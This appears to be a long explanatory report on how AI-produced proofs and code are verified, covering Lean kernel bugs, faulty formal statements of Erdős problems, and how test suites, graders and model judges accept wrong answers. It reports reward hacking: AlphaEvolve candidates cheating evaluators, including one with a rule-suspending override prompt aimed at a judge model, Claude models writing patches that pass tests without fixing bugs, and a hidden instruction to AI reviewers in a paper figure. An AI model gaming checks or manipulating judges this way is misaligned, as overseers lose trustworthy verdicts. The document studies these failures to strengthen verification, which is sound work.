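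DeepMind had seen candidate programs return unexpected types before the study began. It therefore gave the mathematicians an AI critique agent that scanned each new experiment for known loopholes, and a test stage that used little compute. These safeguards caught common problems, but new hacks still appeared during the searches. One user found that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Participants learned to start with short runs, inspect the objects the programs produced, and restart with a corrected evaluator. The mathematicians still published several papers on what they found.

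If an evaluator calls a language model, a candidate can also exploit the evaluator by manipulating that model. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, a cheap model answered questions in a logic puzzle. AlphaEvolve produced a question stating that the model's usual rules were suspended and that it had to answer truthfully.

### Why people trust a kernel

Most of the code in a proof assistant can be wrong without endangering the result. People and AI systems usually write Lean proofs with tactics, which are commands that fill in steps automatically. Each tactic produces a proof term, a complete formal record of its reasoning. A small program called the kernel checks that record, so bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness, according to the Lean manual.

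The trusted base is everything that has to be correct for the verdict to mean what it should. For Lean this includes the kernel, the compiler that built it, the hardware, the statement of the theorem and the logical theory that the kernel implements. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites 1997 work by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a theory like Lean's, and a version of that theory back into set theory with additional axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in the theory would therefore imply a contradiction in that extended set theory, so a software error is the more likely problem.

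The kernel matters more as proofs become too long for people to read. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and is about 500,000 lines long. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines.

### How a submission can pass without proving the theorem

The Lean manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit the system or mislead the reader. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a sensible precaution, since an optimizer rewarded for passing the check may find a way around it.

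A simple way around the checker is to add an axiom that assumes the hard part of the proof. Another is to change a definition or a piece of notation so that a familiar theorem no longer means what it appears to. A submission can also run code, because tactics are programs. According to the Lean manual, they can perform arbitrary actions on the computer where they run, so a submission could use them to interfere with the kernel or bypass it.

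On Lean's discussion forum in May 2025, Rute (2025) called for a secure, official checking tool that would compare theorem statements, trace axioms and have no known exploits. In December, Rute wrote that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks so far but could do so more often. By then Lean had a tool for this purpose, Comparator, which Rute considered in beta at best. Comparator is now the recommended way to check a proof that may be malicious, and FrontierMath Erdős uses it.

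The user of Comparator writes a trusted file that states the theorem without a proof, and the solver supplies a second file with a proof. The settings, described in Lean's documentation, include a list of permitted axioms.

| Way to pass without a proof | Comparator's protection |
|---|---|
| Leave a step unfinished or add an axiom | It rejects axioms that are not on the user's list |
| Change what the theorem means | It compares the theorem with the one in the trusted file |
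| Interfere with the kernel while code runs | It builds the submission in a sandbox and exports the proof for a separate check |
| Exploit an error in the kernel | It can also run Nanoda, an independently written checker |

A correct proof of the wrong statement will still pass.

### The disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The first kernel bugs reported in 2026 were soundness bugs in Rocq (formerly Coq) that people found using Claude. In March, Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, argued that independently written kernels provide strong protection, because a false proof could pass all of them only if they shared a bug.

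In July, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean (2026), malicious code could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the code ran in the same process as the kernel. Such code could already cheat in cruder ways, and the bug did not affect Comparator's separate check. Lean released a fix on July 22.

Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The disproof contained no unfinished steps, and both Lean's kernel and Nanoda accepted it.

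De Moura (2026) explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean lets users define new data types, and a definition can place the new type inside an existing one. For instance, a tree can be a node with a list of smaller trees. To handle such a definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary type and checks it. If the existing type has a parameter that it never uses, the auxiliary type omits whatever the user supplies for that parameter. The kernel therefore never checked what the user supplied, and an invalid expression there could lead to a contradiction.

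A single contradiction is enough to prove any statement. If both P and not-P hold, then "P or Q" holds because P does. But P is also false, so Q must hold, whatever Q is. The disproof therefore contained no information about the Collatz conjecture.

Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug in how it handled expressions that extract one field from a structured piece of data. The false proof contained an expression in that part that Nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so the current version would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the Nanoda bug report.

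On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. They confirmed in the release notes for Lean (2026) that the bug could be exploited even through Comparator, because the exported proof included the invalid expression.

### What independent checking is worth

De Moura argued in March that a false proof could pass both kernels only if they shared a bug, but one proof passed by exploiting a different bug in each. Two checkers with unrelated faults would rarely both accept the same honest mistake, but someone who knows both faults can build a proof that uses them together. The number of bugs a false proof must exploit is therefore a poor guide to how likely one is to be accepted when an optimizer is searching for it.

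In August a false proof got past both kernels again. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Otherwise one proof could contain the number 0 and another the number 1, and their equality would imply 0 = 1. The kernel enforced this rule by testing whether an expression was a proposition, but in some cases where the test was inconclusive, it treated the expression as not being a proposition instead of rejecting it. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), Nanoda also accepted the false proof. Lean's developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, does not have this bug.

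Nanoda did better against the other faults found that summer, many of them by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI with the company's internal models.

| Fault in Lean's kernel or the software it runs on | Nanoda |
|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a nested type (Collatz) | An older version accepted the false proof |
| Several programming mistakes, fixed by August 1 | Caught all of them |
| Verdict on whether two expressions are equal depended on earlier queries | Rejected both false proofs |
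| Faulty test for whether an expression is a proposition | Accepted the false proof |
| Overflowing memory counter on computers with at least 18 GB of free memory | Not affected |

The memory fault was in Lean's runtime, the software that supports programs while they run. The developers also replaced an old version of an arithmetic library whose bugs could produce wrong results in rare cases. Even a kernel that implements the logic correctly can give a wrong answer because of errors in the software it relies on.

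In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the logician Lawrence Paulson argues that Lean's kernel contains too much. In systems based on simpler logics, developers construct recursive functions and complicated data types from a few basic principles, outside the kernel. This takes a lot of tedious work, but a mistake in it cannot produce a contradiction. For people whose main concern is soundness, Paulson recommends the proof assistants HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. He concedes that his own system, Isabelle, has also had soundness bugs, though few.

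Paulson also doubts that storing proofs for independent checkers is worth the memory. On July 30 he wrote that he knew of no case where such a checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed. The table shows several from the following weeks. His argument for a smaller kernel still holds, since the Collatz bug was in the handling of nested types, a feature he would build outside the kernel.

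### Compiled code and verified kernels

In a September example, the security company Trail of Bits derived Fermat's Last Theorem from a contradiction in Lean, without using a kernel bug. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) traces the contradiction to a function that extracts part of a piece of text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition returned empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole original. Lean lets a proof use the result of compiled code, so a proof could combine the two answers to reach a contradiction.

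Lean's editor showed its usual marks for a complete proof. But listing the proof's axioms revealed an extra one, showing that the proof relied on compiled code. Comparator would reject the proof if the user permitted only Lean's three standard axioms. The developers merged a fix for the related memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the mismatch within five days.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that in October Lean added a command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that everything it accepts has an interpretation in set theory. A contradiction has no such interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept one if it runs as written and the set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and its proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. Con-leche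 checks Lean's whole mathematical library, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds.

A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche accept a false proof. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. Running both versions should catch most compiler errors, because Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to have the same bug. The evidence is somewhat circular, since the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's own proof, but people can recheck that proof with other kernels.

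### Few errors, or more to come?

These events may show that running software only approaches exactness. Mathematicians had used Lean heavily for years before its developers made about a dozen fixes to the kernel or the software beneath it between July 22 and August 21. The faults were found when people began searching for them with strong AI models, which suggests that they had gone unnoticed partly for lack of searching. The first repair to the test for propositions was incomplete because another file contained a copy of the faulty code, which the developers also had to fix.

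The more reassuring reading is that such errors are few, can be found, and stay fixed. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that the work to verify lean4lean had already uncovered a soundness bug. Lean's developers now keep the Collatz proof as a public test (*Test "nested-unused-param"*). Fifteen checkers reject it, including Nanoda and the current official kernel, while an old version of the official kernel still accepts it. Triggering the Collatz bug required code that sent a definition straight to the kernel, because Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the invalid expression. A mathematician writing a normal proof would be very unlikely to trigger it by accident.

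De Moura rejects the suggestion that Lean should restrict such code. Someone determined to cheat could write the compiled proof files directly, so the kernel has to reject invalid definitions without relying on any other part of Lean.

The evidence that errors in checkers can be found is stronger than the evidence that they are few. Fixes help only people who use the new versions. But people can recheck a stored proof after a repair, so a theorem accepted by a faulty kernel need not stay in doubt. This is an advantage over a human referee's approval, which cannot be rerun. The soundness premise is therefore best applied to a particular proof and the checkers that have accepted it, rather than to Lean in general.

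Xena takes a similar middle position on the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% of them came with Lean code, but the three that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code. Xena also noted on November 12 that nobody had yet systematically run the further tests that AI-generated Lean code needs.

Some formal proofs are also becoming too large to recheck easily. One recent Lean project has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing mathematical libraries of more than a billion. De Moura writes that the current method of exporting a whole project to external kernels does not scale to that size, and that Lean's developers are working on ways to recheck only the parts that change.

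## Exactly checked objectives that miss what was wanted

A result may pass a flawless, tamper-proof checker and still be useless, because the checker may not test for what people wanted.

### How a specification for sorting grows

GenProg's empty list, one of the surprises that Lehman and colleagues collected, passed because the tests required only that the output be in order.

To fix this, the checker must also require each number to appear equally often in the input and the output, so that the output is a rearrangement of the input. If it tests only whether every number in one list also appears in the other, a program can turn 3, 1, 1 into 1, 3, 3 and still pass.

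For plain numbers, these two clauses provably allow exactly one output for each input, but for other items they can allow several. Suppose a school has an alphabetical list of pupils and sorts it by age. The clauses allow two ten-year-olds to come out in either order, while the school probably wants them to stay alphabetical. Requiring tied items to keep their original order makes the output unique again.

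The specification still sets no limit on running time, so a program could try every possible order of the list until it reached the right one. Twenty pupils have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so this could take 77 years at a billion orders per second. A limit on the number of comparisons would rule that program out, although operation counts leave out the time spent moving data to and from memory. The specification also needs a limit on memory use, because one way to sort 32-bit whole numbers keeps a counter for every possible value, which takes about 4.3 billion counters even for a list of three. The school might also want the program to leave the original file alone and keep the pupils' names private.

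A proof can show that a program meets every clause of its specification, or that the clauses determine the output, but not that the list of clauses is complete. That depends on how people will use the program, which the specification doesn't describe. Each clause above came from imagining a use. A specification can also determine a unique output and still be wrong. For example, a requirement to sort in descending order determines the output even if users need ascending order.

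### Statements that ask a different question

Mathematical conjectures seem less exposed to this problem. Someone who only wants to know whether a conjecture is true doesn't mind if the proof is ugly or slow to check, so only the statement has to be right. But to use a proof assistant, somebody must first translate the statement into its language.

The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* sorted the 291 repaired Lean statements by the cause of the error.

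| Cause | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misused Lean's syntax | 9 | A misplaced bracket |
| Misunderstood a Lean definition or operation | 103 | "All coefficients" included the zeros above a polynomial's degree |
| Mistranslated the text | 140 | The translation left out a hypothesis |
| The source relied on an unstated convention | 23 | A question about large N became one about every N |
| The problem changed as people repeated it | 15 | "At most" became "equal to" |
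| The original question contained a mathematical error | 1 | Erdős problem 728 |

The first three causes, all errors in translation, account for 87% of the repairs. The unstated convention in the table comes from a list of open problems by the mathematician Ben Green. The problem is whether, for any two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members, some sum of a member of one and a member of the other must be composite. An early Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. For N = 1, both sets can only be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. This made the Lean statement false for a reason unrelated to Green's question, which is about large N.

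Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics read every contribution, and language models compare the Lean version with the source. The maintainers also regularly run AlphaProof and other provers on the whole collection, and the results mostly reveal faulty statements.

The maintainers also audited a sample of 100 statements, drawn from solved problems, textbook results and tests, and found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems at least as hard as intended, and four were impossible to prove. Only three weakened the intended claim, an error that lets a solver succeed too easily.

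The statements that a solver manages to prove are not a random sample, so even if only 3% of all statements are faulty, they can make up most of its successes. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 open conjectures have a version in Lean that is much too easy. A solver that settles all 30, along with 1% of the other 970, will have about 40 successes, and three quarters of them will not settle the original conjecture.

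*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose. Mathematicians graded 200 of the most promising as right or wrong and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the problem Erdős intended. The other 50 correctly answered a misreading of the problem, mostly because nobody had given Aletheia the definitions used on Bloom's website. Stating the problems carefully in Lean would have fixed those definitions in advance, but all 50 answers would still have passed the check if the Lean statements had contained the same misreadings.

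### Nine statements and the meaning of "density"

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in Lean. Their agent, AlphaProof Nexus, writes proofs with a language model, revises them using Lean's error messages and can pass smaller steps to AlphaProof. They tried it on all 353 Erdős statements then in the Formal Conjectures collection, and it resolved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. After each success, experts compared the Lean statement with the original conjecture.

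According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which the agent settled four unambiguously. The counts differ because the collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants of others.

| Erdős problem | What the agent settled | Status of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Two of three parts | Open |
| 26 | A weaker variant, whose disproof is a stronger result | Solved |
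| 125 | The question itself | Solved |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős also posed | Open |
| 152 | The question itself | Solved |
| 741 | Both parts, one of them under a particular reading | Listed as solved |
| 846 | The question itself | Solved |

The difficulty with problem 741 is the word "density", which means the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. If the share among the numbers from 1 to N settles on a value as N grows, that value is the set's natural density. For some sets, it never settles. Numbers that begin with the digit 1 make up one ninth of the numbers up to 9, 99 or 999, but more than half of those up to 19, 199 or 1,999. This set has no natural density because the share keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9, which are called its lower and upper densities.

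The first part of the problem starts with a set A for which the sums of two members have positive density. It asks whether one can always split A into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. The answer depends on what "density" means. The agent showed that the answer is no for natural density and, after the wording changed to "upper density", proved that it is yes. The question is still open for lower density.

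Problem 125 needed a similar clarification, but its answer did not change. The problem is whether the set of all numbers a + b has positive density, where a is a sum of distinct powers of 3 and b is a sum of distinct powers of 4. The agent first answered the question for natural density and later proved that the lower density is zero. The later result covers both readings, because the natural density, if it exists, equals the lower density.

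If a problem is ambiguous, the person who posed it can sometimes clarify what they meant. The agent also solved another problem from Green's list, about two families of functions, but it assumed that the functions took real values. Green then explained that he had meant complex values. A numerical search suggested a counterexample to the complex version, and the agent proved that the counterexample was correct. Erdős died in 1996, and Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of problems that Erdős had stated unclearly.

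### Erdős problem 124

In late November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the Lean statement of Erdős problem 124 to Aristotle, a theorem prover built by the company Harmonic. Aristotle found a proof within hours.

The problem concerns a list of whole numbers called bases, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once. In the version that Aristotle solved, the powers include 1, the zeroth power of every base.

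A known result called Brown's criterion is enough to answer it. Put all the powers in increasing order, starting with 1. If each is at most one more than the sum of those before it, then sums of these powers reach every positive whole number. To check the condition, take any power x. For a base d, the powers smaller than x are 1, d, d² and so on, up to the last one before some dᵐ that is at least x. Their sum is

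(dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So x is at most one more than the sum of the powers before it, as required.

The harder version appeared in a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. It allows only powers from dᵏ upwards, where k is at least 1, and requires the bases to have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor. Without the 1s, the argument above fails at the first step, and Aristotle's proof does not appear to cover this version.

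The Lean statement had its own fault, an unintended extra hypothesis. An extra hypothesis normally weakens a theorem, but Aristotle's proof never used this one, so it established the stronger version.

Mathematicians discussed the result on Lean's forum, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). Kevin Buzzard wrote that someone who knew the problem should confirm that the statement was right before anyone got excited. Bloom replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question in this form, in two fairly obscure collections from 1997, but that it was about as hard as a competition problem. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, wrote that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis. Bloom also thought Erdős might have miswritten the question, but saw weak evidence against this in the 1996 paper, which does not mention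 the easy argument, so its authors may have overlooked it.

### Wrong, trivial or badly posed

An accepted proof can disappoint for three reasons that call for different responses.

The Lean statement may mistranslate the question in the source. For example, the early version of Green's problem was proved to fail when N = 1. That proof has no bearing on the problem itself, and the remedy is to correct the translation.

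Even when the statement is faithful, the question may be trivial or unimportant, and a valid answer then has little value. Feng and colleagues credit Aletheia with five apparently new solutions, but their experts judged that none would merit a research paper on its own. A 1981 paper had answered another of the problems in passing, apparently without its authors knowing that Erdős had posed it.

The question may also have been badly posed, so that even a perfect translation misses what its author meant. Problem 728 asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where 4!, for example, means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Both a and b must be larger than εn, and their sum must be larger than n + C log n, where ε and C are given positive numbers. If ε is less than 1, one can simply take a = b = n. Both products are then n! × n!, and the sum, 2n, is larger than n + C log n once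 n is large enough.

The repaired question requires ε to be small and caps a + b at n plus a larger multiple of log n, which rules out the easy answer. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Aristotle produced a Lean proof on January 6, 2026, from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) describes the result as an affirmative answer to a strengthened version, which people take to be the intended one because the original is ambiguous.

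A flawed problem is not always easy to solve. Problem 75 concerns an infinite graph that needs uncountably many colours if no two connected points may share one. Aletheia's solution was correct, and the problem as stated was not trivial. Outside experts then noticed that the website had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős had misstated it. He had stated it correctly in two other papers.

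A proof that exposes a badly posed question is a loophole if people claim it answers the intended problem, but it may still be a discovery about the question. The easy answer to problem 728 showed only that the problem's wording lacked a clause, and nobody learned anything about factorials from it. The disproof in problem 741 is more valuable because, together with the later proof, it shows that two reasonable meanings of "density" give opposite answers, which anyone working on the problem needs to know.

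Problem 124 is harder to classify because inspecting the proof cannot show what Erdős meant to ask. Either he miswrote the question and Aristotle exploited a drafting error, or he meant it as written and Aristotle correctly answered it with an easy argument that he and his co-authors had overlooked. As in the dispute over how to score KataGo's games, both sides can agree that the result is valid and still disagree about which condition it had to meet.

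The official statement of the Navier–Stokes prize problem offers four alternatives, and OpenAI proved the two that allow an outside force to act on the fluid. Its proof fits the official wording, but it does not show whether the equations can break down when no force acts, which is what some people most wanted to know.

### Is a statement easier to check than a proof?

Defenders of formal proof can reply that a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so people can inspect it even if they could never follow the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, while Anthropic's formal proof of it takes 13 million lines. Most of the errors above are also easy to see once someone points them out, and everyone who later tries to prove the statement can use the corrected version.

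But inspecting the statements of hundreds of problems takes time. In *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026), another discussion on Lean's forum, Kevin Barreto, who worked on the Aletheia study, says he pushed for translating its solutions into Lean automatically, but his colleagues decided against it because of the effort needed to check that the statements were right. In the same discussion, Joseph Myers observes that formal proof could help separate Aletheia's 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones, but would not help much in deciding whether the correct ones had proved anything interesting. Feng and colleagues report that the longest and hardest step was finding out whether correct solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem, neither of which a proof assistant can determine.

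The reply is weaker when a short statement rests on long definitions. An early definition in the Formal Conjectures collection was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean assigns a polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, so x + 1 has a coefficient of 0 for x² and all higher powers. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition. A reader who saw only the name "HasOddCoeffs" in a theorem would have had no reason to suspect the error.

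Another error came from borrowing a definition. Erdős problem 274 asks whether one can divide a group into more than one piece, all of different sizes, where each piece is a shifted copy of a subgroup. The first Lean version used the library definition "Partition". The parts of a partition of an ordinary set together contain every element, but for subgroups Lean's definition requires only that the parts generate the whole group, meaning that one can reach every element by combining elements from different parts. The repaired statement uses a definition written for this problem.

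In more advanced areas the definitions may not exist yet. Buzzard's example is the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which equates two quantities attached to an elliptic curve. In November 2025 Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defined elliptic curves but neither quantity. Someone would have to define both before anyone could state the conjecture in one line, and a reader would have to check those definitions as well as the line. Comparator would not do that check, because it treats the user's definitions as correct.

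People can test definitions, however. The Formal Conjectures collection contains 2,144 small test statements, and a test that x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition. Tsoukalas and colleagues also used tests when they had a language model translate 492 conjectures about number sequences into Lean. Before trying a conjecture, their agent had to prove that the Lean definition gave the right first few terms. The agent proved 44 conjectures that people then confirmed were correctly translated and previously unproven.

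A definition can pass every such test and still be wrong in an untested case. Long use gives better evidence. If mathematicians have proved hundreds of familiar theorems from a definition, it probably means what they think it does, because a wrong definition would usually make some of those theorems false. Many of Mathlib's basic definitions have been used this much. The Formal Conjectures collection also relies on 251 files of definitions and lemmas that are not yet in Mathlib, and a reader has more reason to check those line by line.

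## Kinds of verifier, from complete checkers to learned judges

Most of the work people want from AI has no formal statement to prove. Developers who want a repaired program, a fitted curve or a good report must rely on tests, measurements or somebody's judgement. The table orders seven kinds of verifier by how much a pass establishes about a candidate.

| Verifier | What acceptance establishes | What can still be wrong |
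|---|---|---|
| Proof checked by a kernel | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The statement may not mean what people intended |
| Complete check of a finite object | The object meets the written condition | The condition, or the program that tests it |
| Numerical match | Two numbers agree to many digits | They may differ in later digits |
| Test suite | The program passes on the tested inputs | Its behaviour on any other input |
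| Simulator or physical measurement | The candidate worked in the simulator or under the measured conditions | The simulator may be inaccurate, or conditions may change |
| Rubric or language-model judge | A model judged the candidate good | Anything the model misses |
| Human approval | A person judged the candidate good | Anything the person misses |

### Proofs, finite objects and numerical matches

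The kernel faults of 2026 do not give an error rate for ordinary proofs, because most of the false proofs came from people looking for faults. A more common problem is that the formal statement is wrong or hard to read. Xena gives the extreme case of Axiom Math's statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 finite simple groups that belong to no infinite family. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

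The best evidence that the definitions are correct is that the proof succeeded. If a definition had excluded the group it was meant to describe, the list would be missing a simple group, and the theorem would be false and therefore unprovable. But the proof could still succeed if a definition were too broad, because a list with extra entries still contains every simple group.

A program can completely check a finite object, such as a cap set, without a proof assistant, but somebody has to write one for each problem. FrontierMath: Open Problems relies on such programs. Adamczewski and Bloom report that it dropped two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". This could mean that the verifiers accepted wrong solutions, missed right ones, or both. The benchmark also allows some verifiers that provide only strong numerical evidence.

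HorizonMath, another benchmark of open problems, accepts a conjectured formula for an unknown constant if the two agree numerically to high precision. It calls accepted formulas "best regarded as conjectures until proven". Unequal numbers can agree to many digits. For example, e^(π√163) differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than 10⁻¹², so a verifier that compared 25 digits would accept them as equal.

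Pure coincidence is easier to rule out. A search that tries a trillion unrelated formulas should match the first 12 digits of a constant about once by luck, but it has almost no chance of matching 50. But checking more digits does not stop a candidate from writing out the constant's known decimals. HorizonMath therefore uses a language model to reject hard-coded constants, so even this numerical check depends partly on a learned judge.

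### How often test suites accept wrong programs

SWE-bench Verified measures whether AI systems can fix reported faults in real software. Each task has an issue (a description of the fault), a reference fix and a set of tests. A system submits a patch (a change to the code) and succeeds if the patched code passes the tests.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many of these tasks accept a wrong patch. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 127 patches for 49 tasks, trying to pass the tests without fixing the fault. Patches passed on 14 tasks, but on three of those every passing patch was really the reference fix. For the other 11 tasks, a second model wrote short programs that ran each patch and the reference fix on the same inputs. All 11 tasks had accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. One such patch set security options only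 for the file names that appeared in the test.

The rate depends heavily on who is attacking and what counts as wrong. A patch can differ from the reference fix and still be a reasonable solution, so Rajan also did a separate count that included only differences on cases the issue describes.

| Attacker | Tasks accepting a patch that behaves differently | Tasks where it differs on a case in the issue |
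|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages of three runs. All 49 tasks come from two software projects, so the rates may not hold for the whole benchmark. But *Arctic-SWE* (2026) found a similar weakness in a much larger set of training tasks. On 5,351 of 17,861 tasks, or 30%, a plausible but wrong patch, written from the issue alone, got full marks.

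As Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time, so rerunning it does not help. Adding tests does help, but the new tests may introduce errors of their own. MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version has about 105. Zhang audited 2,821 cases in which a program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed that the program was wrong in about 48%.

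Error rates can also measure different things. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses the share of wrong candidates that a verifier accepts. Rajan's main figure is the share of tasks where at least one wrong patch is accepted. Someone who wants to use an accepted patch needs a third figure, the share of accepted patches that are wrong.

These numbers can differ widely even for the same benchmark. On DeepSWE, another set of repair tasks, Rajan's attacks exposed a weakness in 9 of 112 tasks, or 8%, by finding a wrong patch that passed. Among 1,344 passing patches submitted by five leading models, language-model reviewers confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. Rajan treats both counts as lower bounds.

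### Measurements and simulations

Scientific results rarely match a reference exactly, so a grader has to allow some error. Rajan tested 40 graders from Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, by corrupting correct outputs in known ways. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks when the required locations were replaced with "not a number". Another accepted a map whose values were all 1.34 times too large. Fixing that grader requires a scientific decision about how much error a sound method may produce.

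A simulator adds the risk that it doesn't match reality. That risk varies with the simulator and the task, so a single error rate wouldn't be informative. Measuring the real system avoids this problem, but a measurement covers only the conditions under which it was made.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, and says its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles. This is fairly weak evidence, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without one. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about three million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars, which would make the old mileage a poor guide.

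### Learned judges and human referees

A language model can grade almost anything, including work for which nobody can write tests. Rajan measured how reliable such a judge is on a question that running code could often settle. One model wrote new tests to catch wrong patches, and a judge decided whether each test would work. The judge gave 92 approvals. Running the tests could check 61 of them, and 30 of those 61 were wrong. In 14 cases the new test rejected the reference fix, and in 16 it accepted both the reference fix and the wrong patch.

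Discarding every test that rejected the reference fix made the judge more accurate, but it was still wrong on 16 of 42 verdicts. These rates apply only to one model family and one difficult question, but they support Rajan's advice to run the code wherever that can settle the matter.

A candidate can also contain instructions to a learned judge. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes how Nick Brown found an instruction to AI reviewers in a paper's figure, written in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The instruction was to give a balanced but ultimately good review. The publisher later retracted the paper.

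Human experts can consider more than any of the programs above. In the second round of First Proof, which tests AI on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, 30 referees reviewed 39 proofs. Two or three of them read each proof without knowing which system had written it. Besides correctness, they assessed novelty, exposition and citations, and they could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. Adamczewski and Bloom note that these judgements are subjective and that the reviewing has to be repeated for every new system.

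The error rate of such referees is hard to measure, because the usual way to find their mistakes is to ask more experts. Formalization is another way, and Axiom Math's work on the finite simple groups exposed errors that human readers had missed, though it did not establish how often referees approve a false theorem.

### Four properties that come apart

One verifier can be better than another in some respects and worse in others. A verifier may be sound without being complete, and a verifier with either property may still test only part of what people want. Verifiers also differ in whether a candidate can tamper with the check.

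Ray's tests show why a low false-accept rate is not enough. A program called jsonschema, which checks whether data has the required structure, accepted none of 80 wrong answers, but it could not read any of them and would presumably have rejected correct answers in the same format too. Ray also tested math-verify, which checks mathematical answers. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong candidates, all of which mentioned the right number without properly giving it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of all 100 candidates, compared with 90 for math-verify. Both accepted all 40 correct answers, but in other tests the stricter checker could reject correct answers because it reads fewer formats.

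Test suites often accept wrong patches and reject correct ones. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of software repairs. When a test looked too narrow, a language model wrote a patch that followed the task description but differed from the reference fix in the detail the test seemed wrong to require. The researchers then ran the tests on that patch. They concluded that the tests for 1,091 tasks, or 48%, rejected a correct fix. Models from two companies agreed on 963 of these. *Arctic-SWE* likewise found 1,233 tasks whose tests required behaviour that the issue did not mention. Adding tests catches more wrong patches, but it can also lead to more correct ones being rejected.

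Formal proof is incomplete in a different way. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a conjecture could be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case Lean can prove neither the conjecture nor its negation. More practically, an argument may need standard results that nobody has yet added to Mathlib.

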